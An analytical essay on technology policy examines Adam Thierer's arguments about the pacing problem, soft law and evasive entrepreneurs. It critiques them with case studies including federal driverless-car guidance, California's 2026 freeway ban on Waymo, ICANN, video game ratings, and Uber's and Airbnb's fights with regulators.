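# Adam Thierer on the pacing problem, soft law and evasive entrepreneurs

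## The pacing problem and why law falls behind technology

Adam Thierer is an American technology policy analyst who writes about how governments should treat inventions that arrive faster than lawmakers can regulate them. According to the R Street Institute's *Adam Thierer* profile, he worked at the Cato Institute and the Heritage Foundation, spent 12 years at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, and joined R Street, a Washington think tank, in 2022. He still worked there in November 2026, when he contributed to the institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026).

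Thierer wants governments to allow new technologies by default and deal with problems as they arise, a policy he calls permissionless innovation. He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he defines in the book *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance* (2020) as the policy of restricting an innovation until its makers prove it harmless. This is a strong version of the principle. Crootof and Ard (2021), two American law professors, point out in *Structuring Techlaw* that the weakest version holds only that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing protective rules. A person can accept that version and still reject the strong one. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, also accepts precaution where the harm is, for example, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic.

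Thierer builds the rest of his argument on the claim that hard law, meaning binding statutes, regulations and treaties, lags behind technology. Agencies and companies therefore turn to soft law, the informal guidance, standards and codes of conduct that nobody can directly enforce. The old rules remain in force, and evasive entrepreneurs work around them, which puts pressure on officials to reform. These are innovators who do not always conform to legal or social norms. Thierer also defends evasion on other grounds, including a right to earn a living. His case for soft law depends much more on the lag.

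### Where the idea comes from

The pacing problem is the inability of laws and regulations to keep up with technological change. Thierer took the idea from others. In a 2018 essay for The Bridge, a Mercatus Center publication, he credits the writer Larry Downes, who claimed in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." The legal scholar Gary Marchant of Arizona State University gave the problem its academic formulation in a 2011 chapter on the growing gap between emerging technologies and the law. Crootof and Ard doubt that such gaps are common, but they call Marchant's the most definitive statement of the idea.

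Most scholars who write about the gap between technology and law worry about it, but Downes mostly welcomed it. Thierer's view is closer to Downes's. In The Bridge, he calls the idea of a "pacing benefit" generally sound because he sees innovation as the main source of human betterment, but he adds that some technologies could do enough harm to need oversight.

### Three drivers

Thierer's first explanation for the pacing problem is technology itself. Microchips, sensors, wireless networks, cloud computing and machine learning each get cheaper and better, and inventors combine them, so progress in one field leads to progress in the next. He attributes the pace of this "combinatorial innovation" to Moore's Law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's 1965 prediction that computing power would rise exponentially as its relative cost fell. According to figures in The Bridge, the cost of carrying internet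 data fell 60,000-fold, from about $1,200 per megabit per second in 1998 to $0.02 in 2017, and the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from more than $100 million to less than $1,000 in two decades.

For lawmakers, the way technologies combine matters as much as how fast they change, as the smartphone shows. In *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors*, a set of case studies on information and communications technology, Thierer (2020) describes the period when each home had one line and a rotary-dial telephone. Regulators could easily tell what counted as a telephone, and could govern the telephone company through operating licences, price controls and limits on which other businesses it could enter. From the late 1960s, the Federal Communications Commission also separated "basic" communications services, which it regulated as monopolies, from "enhanced" services that ran on computers, which it mostly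 left alone.

A smartphone combines voice calls, photography, maps, shopping, games and live video. When an app sends a voice call over the internet, it does the job of the basic service using the enhanced one, so it is unclear which rules apply under the old categories. Changing those categories takes a new statute or a long agency proceeding, and phones may have new functions by then.

Public demand is the second driver. People are often alarmed by a new device at first, then adopt it, come to depend on it and expect a better one. Officials who would like to withdraw it face voters who use it every day. Jennifer Huddleston, who wrote a 2018 law review article on soft law with Thierer and Ryan Hagemann, writes in The Hill's *Is ‘soft law’ the solution for tech policy problems?* that the telephone took almost 50 years to reach half of US households and the cell phone took five. She cites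 no source, and the five years cannot run from the start of commercial cellular service in 1983, since few Americans owned a cell phone in 1988. Cell phones probably did spread faster than telephones, but by a smaller margin than she claims.

The last factor is government itself, which Thierer describes with two borrowed terms. "Demosclerosis", from the journalist Jonathan Rauch, is a government's gradual loss of the ability to adapt. "Kludgeocracy", from the political scientist Steven Teles, is a state that patches old programmes with temporary fixes until nobody can follow the whole. Congress has few technical staff and little time, so newer technology problems tend to displace earlier ones before a bill passes. Members also prefer to hand hard questions to agencies, which are short of staff too. Thierer relies on a 2017 finding by the consultancy Deloitte that about two-thirds of federal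 regulations have never changed since their adoption and another 17 percent have changed only once.

That statistic counts amendments, but a rule can remain effective without being amended. Crootof and Ard give the example of a ban on lead paint, which would still be necessary even if every builder obeyed it. Thierer also quotes a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official who said that the agency could not go after hundreds of "rogue" stem cell clinics at once, but the official was describing a shortage of enforcers rather than outdated rules.

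If government kept getting slower, it would fall behind even technology that advanced at a constant speed. To the extent that this is the problem, the obvious remedy is to fix government. Thierer would welcome more expertise in Congress and a clean-up of old rules, but he expects little of either. He notes that, as of 2022, the last serious effort to deregulate a major sector and abolish its regulators was roughly 40 years old. In his view, the same paralysis blocks both repeal and new regulation.

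### The Collingridge dilemma and soft determinism

Scholars of technology and society often describe the difficulty in the terms David Collingridge used in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He observed that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences while it is young, and that by the time the bad ones appear, the technology is usually so embedded in the economy and daily life that it is extremely difficult to control.

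Thierer argued in 2018 that this dilemma is in a sense the pacing problem restated, with more emphasis on society's dependence on technology and an implied remedy of controlling technologies while they are still manageable. Many scholars infer the same remedy. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach called for "upstream" governance before a technology becomes entrenched, and the law professor Nathan Cortez argued that early, decisive regulation can benefit new technologies. Thierer regards such proposals as the precautionary principle under friendlier names. He complains that they seldom include a detailed plan. When they do, as with the proposed federal robotics commission, he objects that innovators would need permission because of harms that are still hypothetical.

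That restatement leaves out part of Collingridge's dilemma, though. A faster legislature would solve the pacing problem, but it would be no better at predicting what a young technology will do. Thierer could have used that half of the dilemma to argue for waiting. The other half is more awkward for him, because he treats the public's attachment to new technology as a powerful check on regulators who want to undo its spread, while Collingridge thought the same attachment made harmful technology hard to control. Crootof and Ard describe how, without early cybersecurity rules, manufacturers built internet-connected appliances, voting machines and satellites that hackers can break into, and neither households nor governments are willing to pay for the overhaul.

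Regulators can also gather evidence while restricting a technology early. A moratorium can allow time for controlled study, and a regulator can require developers to hand over data. The FDA provides a detailed model, since it has long required companies to produce evidence that a new drug is safe before they sell it. But some patients die while waiting for a treatment that would have helped them.

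The claim that technology outpaces law can lead to hard technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own logic and leaves society to adjust, which Thierer rejects. He subscribes to "soft determinism", which the historian Merritt Roe Smith defined as the view that technological change drives social change but also responds to social pressures. On this view, the internet and some other technologies weaken the older tools of regulation, but nation-states and politics survive, and societies muddle through to a new balance.

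Thierer also concedes that technology strengthens governments. He cites the economist Tyler Cowen's argument that modern transport and communications networks greatly helped the state to grow in the twentieth century. Crootof and Ard list tools, such as thermal imaging and GPS trackers, that extended what the police could find out, and connected devices that let companies enforce contract terms they previously could not monitor. In these cases technology made existing rules easier to enforce. Soft determinism is consistent with technology either weakening or strengthening the law, but it is not enough on its own to predict which will happen.

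### Does a lag show that law has failed?

Will Rinehart, another technology policy analyst, suggested in 2018 that the pacing problem may simply be uncertainty. He borrowed the theory of real options, which the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied to investment. A firm may do well to wait before building a factory, even if building today looks profitable, when it cannot recover the cost, does not know what the factory will earn and can choose when to build. Rinehart saw the same features in regulation because governments rarely repeal rules, the benefits are uncertain, and governments have some choice about when to act.

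Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a rule costs society 10 and can't be undone. It prevents harm worth 30 if a technology turns out to be dangerous, which has a 40 percent chance. Regulating now is worth 0.4 × 30 − 10 = 2. Waiting to learn whether the technology is dangerous, and regulating only if it is, is worth 0.4 × (30 − 10) = 8, minus the expected harm in the meantime. Waiting is better as long as that expected harm is below 6.

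A legislature that waits on these terms is doing its job even though it lags behind technology. Thierer's evidence about rules that nobody updates even supports Rinehart's argument, since it suggests how hard a mistake is to undo. So does an example from the late 1960s and 1970s, when some international lawyers proposed whole treaty systems for weather modification, a technology that, as Crootof and Ard note, never materialised.

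But regulators who wait sometimes lose the option to regulate later. People knew by the 1920s that leaded petrol endangered health, yet industry lobbyists held off regulation for more than 50 years. Crootof and Ard's explanation is that the makers of a safe product have every reason to fight a mistaken restriction, while the victims of a harmful product that regulators mistakenly permit are often scattered, each with too little at stake to organise a campaign. The options calculation, at least in the simple form above, leaves out this imbalance, and the omission seems to be the most serious gap in the case for waiting.

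Rinehart also argued that every technology creates the possibility of new accidents but only some of them happen, so law needs flexible ways to handle actual problems, not an answer to every imaginable one. Thierer would hardly dispute this. Rinehart's other objection was that society's ability to adapt limits how fast people adopt new technology, so technology cannot outpace society. This counts against Downes, who claimed that social and economic systems fall behind along with legal ones. It counts less against Thierer, because the public can get used to home drones or ride-hailing years before Congress does.

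Crootof and Ard challenge the premise more directly. They call the claim that law cannot keep up "facile", because most existing law applies to most new technologies most of the time. Someone who invents a new gadget must follow commercial law when selling it and can be sued for hitting someone with it. They accept that real lags exist but consider them exceptions. More often, they say, the problem is uncertainty of a few recurring kinds. With a self-driving car, for example, it may be unclear whether speed limits written for human drivers apply, whether they should apply if their purpose was to allow for slow human reactions, and whether a court, a legislature or an agency should decide. Earlier technologies raised similar questions, and lawyers who treat each invention as unprecedented lose what their predecessors learned. The smartphone fits this description fairly well, because regulators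 had plenty of law for its functions, but the legal categories no longer matched the device.

Thierer has a partial reply, because he never denied the role of general law. In both his 2020 book and his 2022 paper, he counts product liability, design defects law and other court remedies among the ways society governs new technology. The pacing problem then concerns statutes and agency rules for particular technologies and sectors. This is a more modest claim than the "twilight of the traditional regulatory system" that he, Hagemann and Huddleston announced in their 2018 article *Soft Law for Hard Problems*.

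There is little evidence either way on whether the gap is growing. Thierer describes it as growing relentlessly, and he cites falling prices and statements by consultants and US intelligence analysts that product cycles are getting shorter, but none of this measures the gap. Measuring it would require timing the interval between each technology's arrival and the legal response, for many technologies over many decades.

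The dates in his antitrust example also don't fit. In The Bridge he writes that the government settled with Microsoft for far less than it wanted because the market had moved on, and he names Firefox and Chrome as the competitors that emerged. But the Justice Department reached its settlement in 2001, three years before the first full release of Firefox and seven before Chrome. Crootof and Ard also give no count when they call lags exceptional. They do cite one fast response, a law on deepfakes (artificially generated videos) that Congress passed roughly a year after the public first became aware of them. The law only required intelligence officials to report foreign use of deepfakes in American politics, and Crootof and Ard attribute its speed to politicians' fear for themselves.

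Many authors who say that law lags behind technology rely on the same source, so their wide agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper published by George Washington University, calls the lag a "classic pattern" and cites Marchant, as Thierer does. Its explanation is closer to Rinehart's, since it stresses how little anyone knows about a technology while it is emerging. It recommends adaptive regulation, in which regulators review their rules periodically and revise them as they learn.

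In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, agrees that lawmaking is slow but argues that it shouldn't try to catch up with technology. He blames "ossification", in which agencies must complete so many analyses and reviews, and prepare for so many lawsuits, that a rule about a fast-moving technology may rest on outdated assumptions by the time it takes effect. He would leave most of the work to courts, which can apply old principles of negligence, contract and fraud to new facts, and he endorses Thierer's permissionless innovation by name.

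Dickinson's case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Congress aimed it at hackers, then widened it in 1996 to cover practically any computer with an internet connection. As computers became common in offices, an employee who checked personal email at work could arguably break a federal anti-hacking law. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2021. The example is persuasive as a warning about statutes that target one technology, but less so as an argument for relying on courts, because the fix came 25 years after the amendment and lower courts had disagreed for decades. Broad drafting doesn't reliably prevent the problem either. Dickinson himself reports that Congress tried to make the Copyright Act of 1976 neutral between technologies, but home video recorders and streaming still produced disputes that its drafters had not foreseen.

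Thierer and Dickinson disagree about what should fill the gap that slow lawmaking leaves. Thierer looks to soft law, while Dickinson counts the shift from formal rules to agency guidance among the harms of ossification, because it makes government less transparent and shields regulators from democratic accountability.

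## How soft law works and where it fails

In *Soft Law for Hard Problems*, Hagemann, Huddleston and Thierer argued that soft law was already the dominant way of governing new technology in the United States. They supported this with a partial inventory of informal measures, mostly federal, concentrating on driverless cars, commercial drones, advanced medical technology and the Internet of Things (everyday objects with an internet connection). They expected soft law to keep replacing hard law "for better or worse", and suggested ways to limit the risks of soft law.

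### Hard law, soft law and "soft criteria"

Hard law consists of binding rules that officials adopt through formal procedures. A US agency writing such a rule usually has to publish a proposal and take public comments, and it often has to compare costs with benefits. Repealing a rule requires much the same steps, so Thierer counts deregulation as hard law too. He suggests that people who want deregulation but can't get it may accept soft law as second best.

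The three authors borrow their definition of soft law from Marchant and Braden Allenby: "instruments or arrangements that create substantive expectations that are not directly enforceable." They call the non-binding documents that carry out soft law "soft criteria", as Hagemann explains in the American Action Forum's *What Policymakers Need to Know About “Soft Law”*. These include guidance documents, advisory circulars, policy statements, opinion letters, voluntary standards and lists of best practices. An agency can also hold workshops, consult companies informally, educate the public or set up a "sandbox", in which a company tries out a product under supervision and modified rules.

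Hagemann thinks soft criteria get their legitimacy from the multistakeholder process, a negotiation in which government, industry, academics and civil society seek consensus on standards or practices. The usual host is the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. In July 2012 it opened talks on how mobile apps should disclose their data practices to users, and a year later the participants finished a code of conduct. Similar talks produced five voluntary privacy practices for drones in 2016. The agency picks the subject and the participants work out the details, an arrangement Thierer describes as "government steers and industry rows".

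An inventory of such measures can show that soft law is common, but showing that it is dominant also requires weighing the binding rules in the same sectors. Thierer's 2020 list of soft law for drones, for example, includes a Federal Aviation Administration circular that explains how to comply with a binding rule. Many medical devices still need the FDA's permission before sale. In these two sectors, much of the guidance explains binding law. Driverless cars better fit the thesis that soft law dominates, because little binding federal law was written for them.

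### Ten years of guidance on driverless cars

The federal government issued its first major policy on driverless cars in September 2016, under President Obama. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) expected companies to meet its existing safety standards and address eleven further areas, according to Miller, Beales and Pérez (2016) in *NHTSA’s Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*. The agency also raised the possibility of certifying vehicles before sale and approving later software updates. The Niskanen Center, the think tank where Hagemann worked, would support the policy only if NHTSA made changes, including pulling back from such powers.

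In 2017 members of Congress proposed a national framework for driverless cars in two bills, the SELF DRIVE Act and the AV START Act, but both stalled. That September the Department of Transportation, under President Trump, replaced the 2016 policy with "A Vision for Safety 2.0" and moved away from approval in advance. Thierer describes the old regulatory language of "shall" and "must" as giving way to "should consider".

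The department then held workshops and a summit with manufacturers, researchers, state and local officials and advocacy groups, and published version 3.0 in October 2018. This version extended the guidance to trucks and other surface vehicles, and in it the department announced that it would no longer assume that a driver is human. The binding Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards still rested on that assumption in many places, and guidance can't amend them. So the department also promised a formal rulemaking, as JD Supra reported. In 2019 it set up a council for technologies that fit none of its existing divisions, and the council issued its own guidance in 2020.

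Thierer and his co-authors liked the version numbers, which they saw as a sign that officials had begun to treat policy as something to update, like software. But the largest change came between the first two versions, within a year and after a change of president, so politics was probably a bigger cause than anything engineers had learned.

Hagemann credited the guidance with helping to avoid a patchwork of state and federal rules. At about the same time, he, Thierer and Huddleston wrote in the Mercatus Center's *'Soft Law' Is Eating the World* that a patchwork existed and was deterring some companies. They cited Audi, which kept a self-driving feature of its new A8 out of the American market even though no rule explicitly prohibited it. Four years later, Thierer was still asking how the federal guidance would affect the patchwork of state policies.

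The Center for Auto Safety's *Comment on AV 3.0* (2018) objected that voluntary guidance kept the public from getting basic information about how safe self-driving cars were. Another safety group, quoted in Streetsblog USA's *Feds Will Allow Self-Driving Cars to Keep Safety Performance Secret* (2018), said that companies could publish "glossy marketing brochures" instead of data. NHTSA started collecting crash reports from the companies in 2021, but it used a binding order.

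By 2026 the federal government was moving partly back towards hard law. The Trump administration was working on new safety requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In September it also announced a national strategy, which the US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* describes as a plan to prioritise safety and cut red tape.

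California acted first when its Department of Motor Vehicles banned the driverless taxi company Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and that another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Earlier corrective measures had not kept the cars out of construction zones. Waymo replied that the incidents near the Highway 101 site involved no collisions or injuries. The order covered only California, but the company suspended freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

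In 2022 Thierer worried that regulators without formal rules might change course and suddenly withdraw their support from innovators. In this case the sudden change came from a regulator with formal powers, the DMV, which added a restriction to Waymo's permit without needing a new statute. Agencies can therefore use hard law quickly when a legislature has already given them the power to act case by case, which weakens the argument that the pacing problem leaves only soft law.

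The ban doesn't mean that driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo's own analyses found that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Supporters of light federal oversight can fairly cite that record, although Waymo built up part of it under California's permits. In The Regulatory Review's *The Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), Mark Fagan of the Harvard Kennedy School argues that the federal government should define and certify safety requirements while states oversee daily operation. That would revive something like the certification that the department abandoned in 2017.

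### The 2020 case studies

Thierer's 2020 article looks at older examples of soft law from domain names, online content, privacy and cybersecurity. He wrote it for an Arizona State University project on what artificial intelligence policy could learn from soft law elsewhere. The ASU College of Law wanted the project to cover failures as well as successes. He drew on dozens of interviews, according to the Technology Liberation Front's *New Jurimetrics Article* (2021), and on his own experience in multistakeholder talks.

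His most successful case is the domain name system, which links memorable names to computers' numerical addresses. In the late 1990s the US government began to hand its management to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation in California, but kept a supervisory contract. That contract expired in September 2016, after two years of multistakeholder negotiation. Lawrence Strickling and Jonah Force Hill, who had helped to run the handover, call it the most successful demonstration of the approach in history. Richard Hill, a critic, conceded that it was very transparent.

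Yet ICANN is a private monopoly. When Amazon wanted the .amazon domain, a committee of governments that advises ICANN held up the request for several years, and the company had nowhere else to apply. ICANN's decisions are soft law in the sense that no legislature enacted them, but applicants can hardly treat them as optional.

Video game ratings also lasted. In 1994, under pressure from lawmakers over violent games, the industry founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB). Console makers such as Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo agreed to build in controls that let parents block games by rating. Courts later struck down state laws that restricted children's access to games, and the ratings became the main form of governance.

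In 1999 Microsoft, AOL, British Telecom and others tried something similar for the web. Their Internet Content Rating Association (ICRA) asked websites to label their own content so that browsers could filter it. Few sites did, so a parent using the filter had to either block every unlabelled site, which meant most of the web, or allow them all. The scheme was never widely used, and its backers eventually abandoned it.

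Thierer's explanation is that the ESRB had a limited number of professional products to rate and needed only a few large companies to cooperate, while ICRA needed countless website owners to volunteer. This comparison is the most informative part of the article, because the two schemes had much the same purpose. But it can't separate the effects of scale and powerful enforcers, since ICRA was at a disadvantage on both. Thierer also judges the ESRB by its longevity, visibility and adaptability, which are signs that the scheme survived, and he acknowledges that people still debate how effective it is.

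The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), from the early 2000s, applied ICRA's labeling design to the data that websites collected. It also failed, probably for the same reason. Do Not Track was a proposed browser standard that would have let users turn off tracking by websites and advertisers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supported it, but industry and privacy advocates could not agree on what it should cover. Scale was probably less of a problem here than the fact that many of the companies made money from tracking. Marchant observes in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* that guidelines work better when every company has its own reason to follow them, such as making its products work with other companies' products.

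In 2014 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary set of standards and practices for managing risk, and revised it in 2018. Insurers encourage companies to adopt it by charging them lower premiums. Thierer contrasts such efforts with a 2003 law against unwanted email that did little to stop it. However, he gives no figures on whether companies that use the framework suffer fewer breaches.

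Case studies like these can show how soft law works and suggest what makes it break down. They can't show how often it succeeds or whether hard law would have done better, because Thierer chose them from a field where he considers soft law the norm and did not match them with similar problems under binding rules. He also holds soft law to a low standard by comparing it with the likely alternative, which he says may be no governance at all. That is reasonable if Congress would have done nothing anyway. But Hagemann (2018), in *All Roads Lead to Soft Law*, argues that soft law has the benefit of relieving the pressure on policymakers to act before harm occurs. If it does relieve that pressure, soft law helps cause the inaction that Thierer uses to justify it.

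Thierer admits the irony that soft law, a decentralised method, may need a large private institution to run it when the problem is big enough. He thinks it works better on technical matters than on safety or privacy, where participants disagree about what the words mean. Do Not Track suggests that technical questions are hard to separate from questions of value, because a technical standard can contain a dispute about values. He accepts that openness builds trust but thinks negotiators may need some privacy to speak frankly, so he would allow limited closed talks and keep most proceedings and major decisions public. He also thinks each additional participant makes the process more representative but agreement harder to reach.

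### Too weak and too strong

Critics often complain that soft law lacks enforcement power. Thierer responds that precautionary rules can block useful inventions and that soft law provides some governance where no hard law applies, according to the Mercatus Center's *Soft Law*, a summary of two chapters of his 2020 book.

The best evidence for the critics comes from the same Arizona State project. In *Environmental Soft Law As a Governance Strategy*, Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, examined three voluntary environmental schemes: the ISO 14001 standard for environmental management, certification of sustainable forests, and LEED ratings for energy-efficient buildings. He concluded that soft law is appealing in theory but can achieve quite little in practice. ISO 14001 suggests one reason, since a company earns the certificate for having a system to manage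 its environmental effects, not for cutting pollution to a particular level. Coglianese does not reject soft law, but he thinks officials should rely on it only if they recognize its limits.

Other critics say that soft law is too strong. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Limits of ‘Soft Law’ Approach to Tech Regulation* warns of "regulatory dark matter", a term used by the institute's Wayne Crews for guidance that is non-binding in theory but that agencies and companies treat as law. Thierer himself gives examples. The FDA's 2016 guidance on the cybersecurity of medical devices carries the words "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" on every page, but he notes that companies tend to follow such documents to avoid attention from the agency. For decades the Federal Communications Commission wrote to broadcasters with questions about their programmes. It very rarely revoked a licence,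 but the possibility was often enough to change what went on air, and people in the industry called this "regulation by raised eyebrow".

Thierer does not fully answer this objection. He asks when advice becomes a threat and whether it is fair to hold companies to practices that no agency formally adopted, but he leaves both questions open.

The two complaints mostly apply to different agencies, so both can be true. Thierer observes that older agencies with extensive powers give companies more direction and expect them to comply. The FDA can keep a device off the market, so companies take its suggestions seriously. The NTIA has no comparable power over app developers, and its codes depend on goodwill. If soft law works because hard law backs it, Dickinson's objection that guidance shields regulators from accountability is most serious where soft law works best.

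Hagemann also lists as drawbacks capture by industry and the opposite danger, that opponents of technology will use informal talks to shape the rules. In defending multistakeholder processes, he cites Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who argued in 1992 that public interest groups keep regulators honest if the groups have the same information as the regulator, a seat at the table and an equal right to sue. The NTIA's talks give these groups a seat but no right to sue, so when privacy groups failed to win limits on facial recognition in 2015, they could only walk out.

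The remaining drawback on Hagemann's list is legal uncertainty. He weighs it against the chance to learn by trial and error, which long-lasting rules make harder. The balance probably depends on how long a company needs to earn back its investment. An app developer can adapt to new guidance within weeks, but a carmaker designs a vehicle years before selling it, so it has more to lose when officials reverse their guidance within a year.

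### Mixtures of hard and soft law

Thierer argues that governments can combine soft law with formal regulation. To reduce unwanted automated phone calls, for instance, the Federal Communications Commission encouraged companies to develop a technical standard for verifying who is calling, then used formal regulatory action to promote it. Engineers kept control of the details, and the agency's backing gave phone companies more reason to adopt the standard.

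Marchant now makes such combinations the centre of his advice. In *The Hard Law-Soft Law Nexus*, Marchant, Martins and Gupta (2026) identify six hybrid models and apply them to driverless cars. They studied public comments on two federal proposals, one from the end of the first Trump administration and one from the end of Biden's. About half of the commenters firmly supported hard law, and about half supported soft law just as firmly. Each of the six hybrids also had some support, as did two further models. Marchant and his colleagues conclude that a hybrid is the most promising direction. Their evidence suggests that both camps could accept one, which is useful after a decade of stalled bills, but public comments can't show which model would prevent more crashes.

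Thierer, too, favors a mix of soft and hard law. In 2022 he wrote that critics who call for hard law are right in many cases, and that existential risks need more immediate regulatory attention than other concerns. For driverless cars, he expected agencies to supplement guidance with investigations, recalls and action against deceptive advertising, and he named Elon Musk's inflated claims about Tesla's "full self-driving" feature as a possible target. He, Hagemann and Huddleston also counted on the courts, where people injured by a faulty car can sue.

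Most of these remedies apply only after something has gone wrong, such as an injury, a defect or a false claim. California's DMV could stop Waymo's freeway service before anyone was hurt at the construction site because the company needed the state's permission to operate. Thierer usually opposes such requirements because they make innovators ask for permission first.

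## Evasive entrepreneurs and rule-breaking as a route to reform

Thierer's 2020 book is mainly about people who go ahead without the permits he objects to. He argues that society should tolerate, and often embrace, some evasion because it gives people useful products, lets them earn a living as they choose and pushes officials to drop rules that no longer make sense. He admits that successful evasion is easy to defend afterwards, and says he wants to defend the process that leads to it. That is harder, because the same process also leads to failures.

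He has a point about the barriers. Barry and Pollman (2016) report in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* that fewer than 5 percent of Americans worked in jobs that required a licence in 1950, compared with more than 30 percent by the mid-2010s. Utah required would-be hair braiders to complete nearly two years of school and pay $16,000 in tuition.

### Evasion, legal change and disobedience

Thierer's definition of an evasive entrepreneur covers hobbyists as well as companies. Two Swedish economists, Elert and Henrekson (2016), had already given the term a narrower meaning in *Evasive entrepreneurship*. They trace it to a 2004 article by Coyne and Leeson and limit it to profit-driven businesses that use an innovation to get around formal rules. They distinguish this from lobbying, though one person can do both. Silvio Berlusconi, for example, got around Italy's public monopoly on national television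 by having local stations broadcast the same programmes simultaneously, and later used political office to change the rules directly.

A regulatory entrepreneur, a term coined by the law professors Barry and Pollman, sets out to change the law as part of their business model. Thierer counts all regulatory entrepreneurs as evasive, but Barry and Pollman's definition doesn't require breaking a rule. Their examples include Google, which invested in self-driving cars expecting to persuade states to allow them on public roads, and Tesla, which needed states to lift bans on carmakers selling directly to customers.

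Technological civil disobedience is the refusal to obey a rule, and consumers can commit it as well as entrepreneurs. Someone who flies a drone without registering it, for example, may not be starting a business or hoping to change anything.

### How a company becomes too big to ban

Evasion depends on weaknesses in the rules. Elert and Henrekson list rules that conflict or differ between places, activities that no rule covers, and rules that cost too much to enforce. In 1984 the Swedish entrepreneur Olof Stenhammar opened an electronic exchange for stock options after realising that Sweden's stock market monopoly did not cover them.

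In Thierer's terms, options trading in Sweden was "born free" because no existing regime applied to it. A technology is "born captive" if it falls under an old regime from the start. On the podcast *When Innovation Breaks Rules*, he told the host Trevor Burrus that drones were born captive because the Federal Aviation Administration immediately tried to fit them into old categories. Innovators have much more to evade when a technology is born captive, so companies try to influence how theirs is classified. Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, liked to say that Uber was a technology company and that cities should not regulate it like a taxi firm.

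Uber launched even though most cities regulated taxis heavily. Barry and Pollman cite a report that it ignored a cease-and-desist demand from regulators in San Francisco, its first city. It then grew quickly, partly by selling rides at a loss. In San Francisco and Los Angeles it cut fares by 25 percent and paid drivers the difference. Low fares attracted riders, who would complain if a politician tried to take the service away.

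By that stage a ban was politically risky. When Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Uber to stop, the company hired lobbyists and sent its users the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds emailed him. Within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone, and a temporary permit followed some weeks later. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed to cap Uber's growth. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that always predicted a 25-minute wait. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan.

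Officials then bargained, and the result was usually lighter rules. In September 2013 California became the first state to regulate ride-hailing companies, requiring licences, driver training and insurance. Elert and Henrekson consider these rules less rigid than taxi rules. The bargains did not always last. In August 2018 New York City stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars, three years after Uber had defeated the same idea.

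Airbnb took a similar course. Its hosts typically did not pay hotel taxes or meet the zoning and safety rules that apply to hotels, and New York rarely enforced the fines. San Francisco changed its housing law in 2014 to allow short-term rentals. The next year Airbnb spent $8.4 million there to defeat a ballot measure that would have restricted them, and its volunteers knocked on more than 285,000 doors. Airbnb eventually lost in New York. Since September 2023 the city has required hosts to register and barred platforms from handling bookings for those who don't, and short-stay listings have fallen steeply.

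Riders gained a lot from Uber. New York had expanded its cab fleet from roughly 12,000 to 13,000 in 75 years, according to Barry and Pollman, and Uber added almost 12,000 cars in four years. Cohen, Hahn and colleagues, some of whom worked for Uber, estimated in 2016 that American riders got $6.8 billion more in value from its basic service in 2015 than they paid for it. Thierer stresses that economists had recommended opening taxi markets for decades with almost no success, which is his best evidence that evasion can achieve reforms that argument can't.

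### Moving elsewhere

An innovator who dislikes the rules in one place can also threaten to leave. Thierer calls this innovation arbitrage and gave an example in the Technology Liberation Front's *Innovation Arbitrage, Technological Civil Disobedience & Spontaneous Deregulation* (2016). The hacker George Hotz planned to sell a $999 kit from his company, Comma.ai, that would let ordinary cars partly drive themselves. In October 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration urged him to delay until he could ensure it was safe. Hotz cancelled the product and announced "Hello from Shenzhen, China." A month later he released the code for free, arguing that the agency regulates products, not open-source software.

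Thierer acknowledged that Hotz might be bluffing, and Comma.ai stayed in California. But he thought even a bluff should make officials consider what they could lose. A threat to leave is most credible for software and research, which can move. Uber could not serve New Yorkers from Ohio, so it relied on its riders for leverage.

Thierer also warns officials of a "compliance paradox", in which tighter rules lead to more evasion and more trouble enforcing them. Uber's conduct in France fit this pattern at first. After a new law made its UberPop service illegal, the company kept advertising on the radio and paid its drivers' fines. But it suspended the service in July 2015, days after the police detained two of its executives. New York similarly got results with Airbnb once it regulated the platform as well as thousands of hosts. The paradox probably holds when officials must chase many small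 offenders, but it is much weaker when the offenders all depend on one company that officials can find and penalize.

### Exit, voice and a check on government

To explain why evasion might improve government, Thierer borrows two terms from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a company or a government can complain, which Hirschman called voice, or leave, which he called exit. Complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could leave. Thierer's *Voice, Exit, and Innovation* (2020) treats innovation as a mild form of exit. A rider who switches from taxis to Uber has left the taxi system without leaving the city, and Uber can then negotiate with the city from a stronger position.

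Thierer believes that courts and legislatures now restrain the American state mostly in name only, and that technological change "may become the most important check on government power". He says this may be his most controversial claim.

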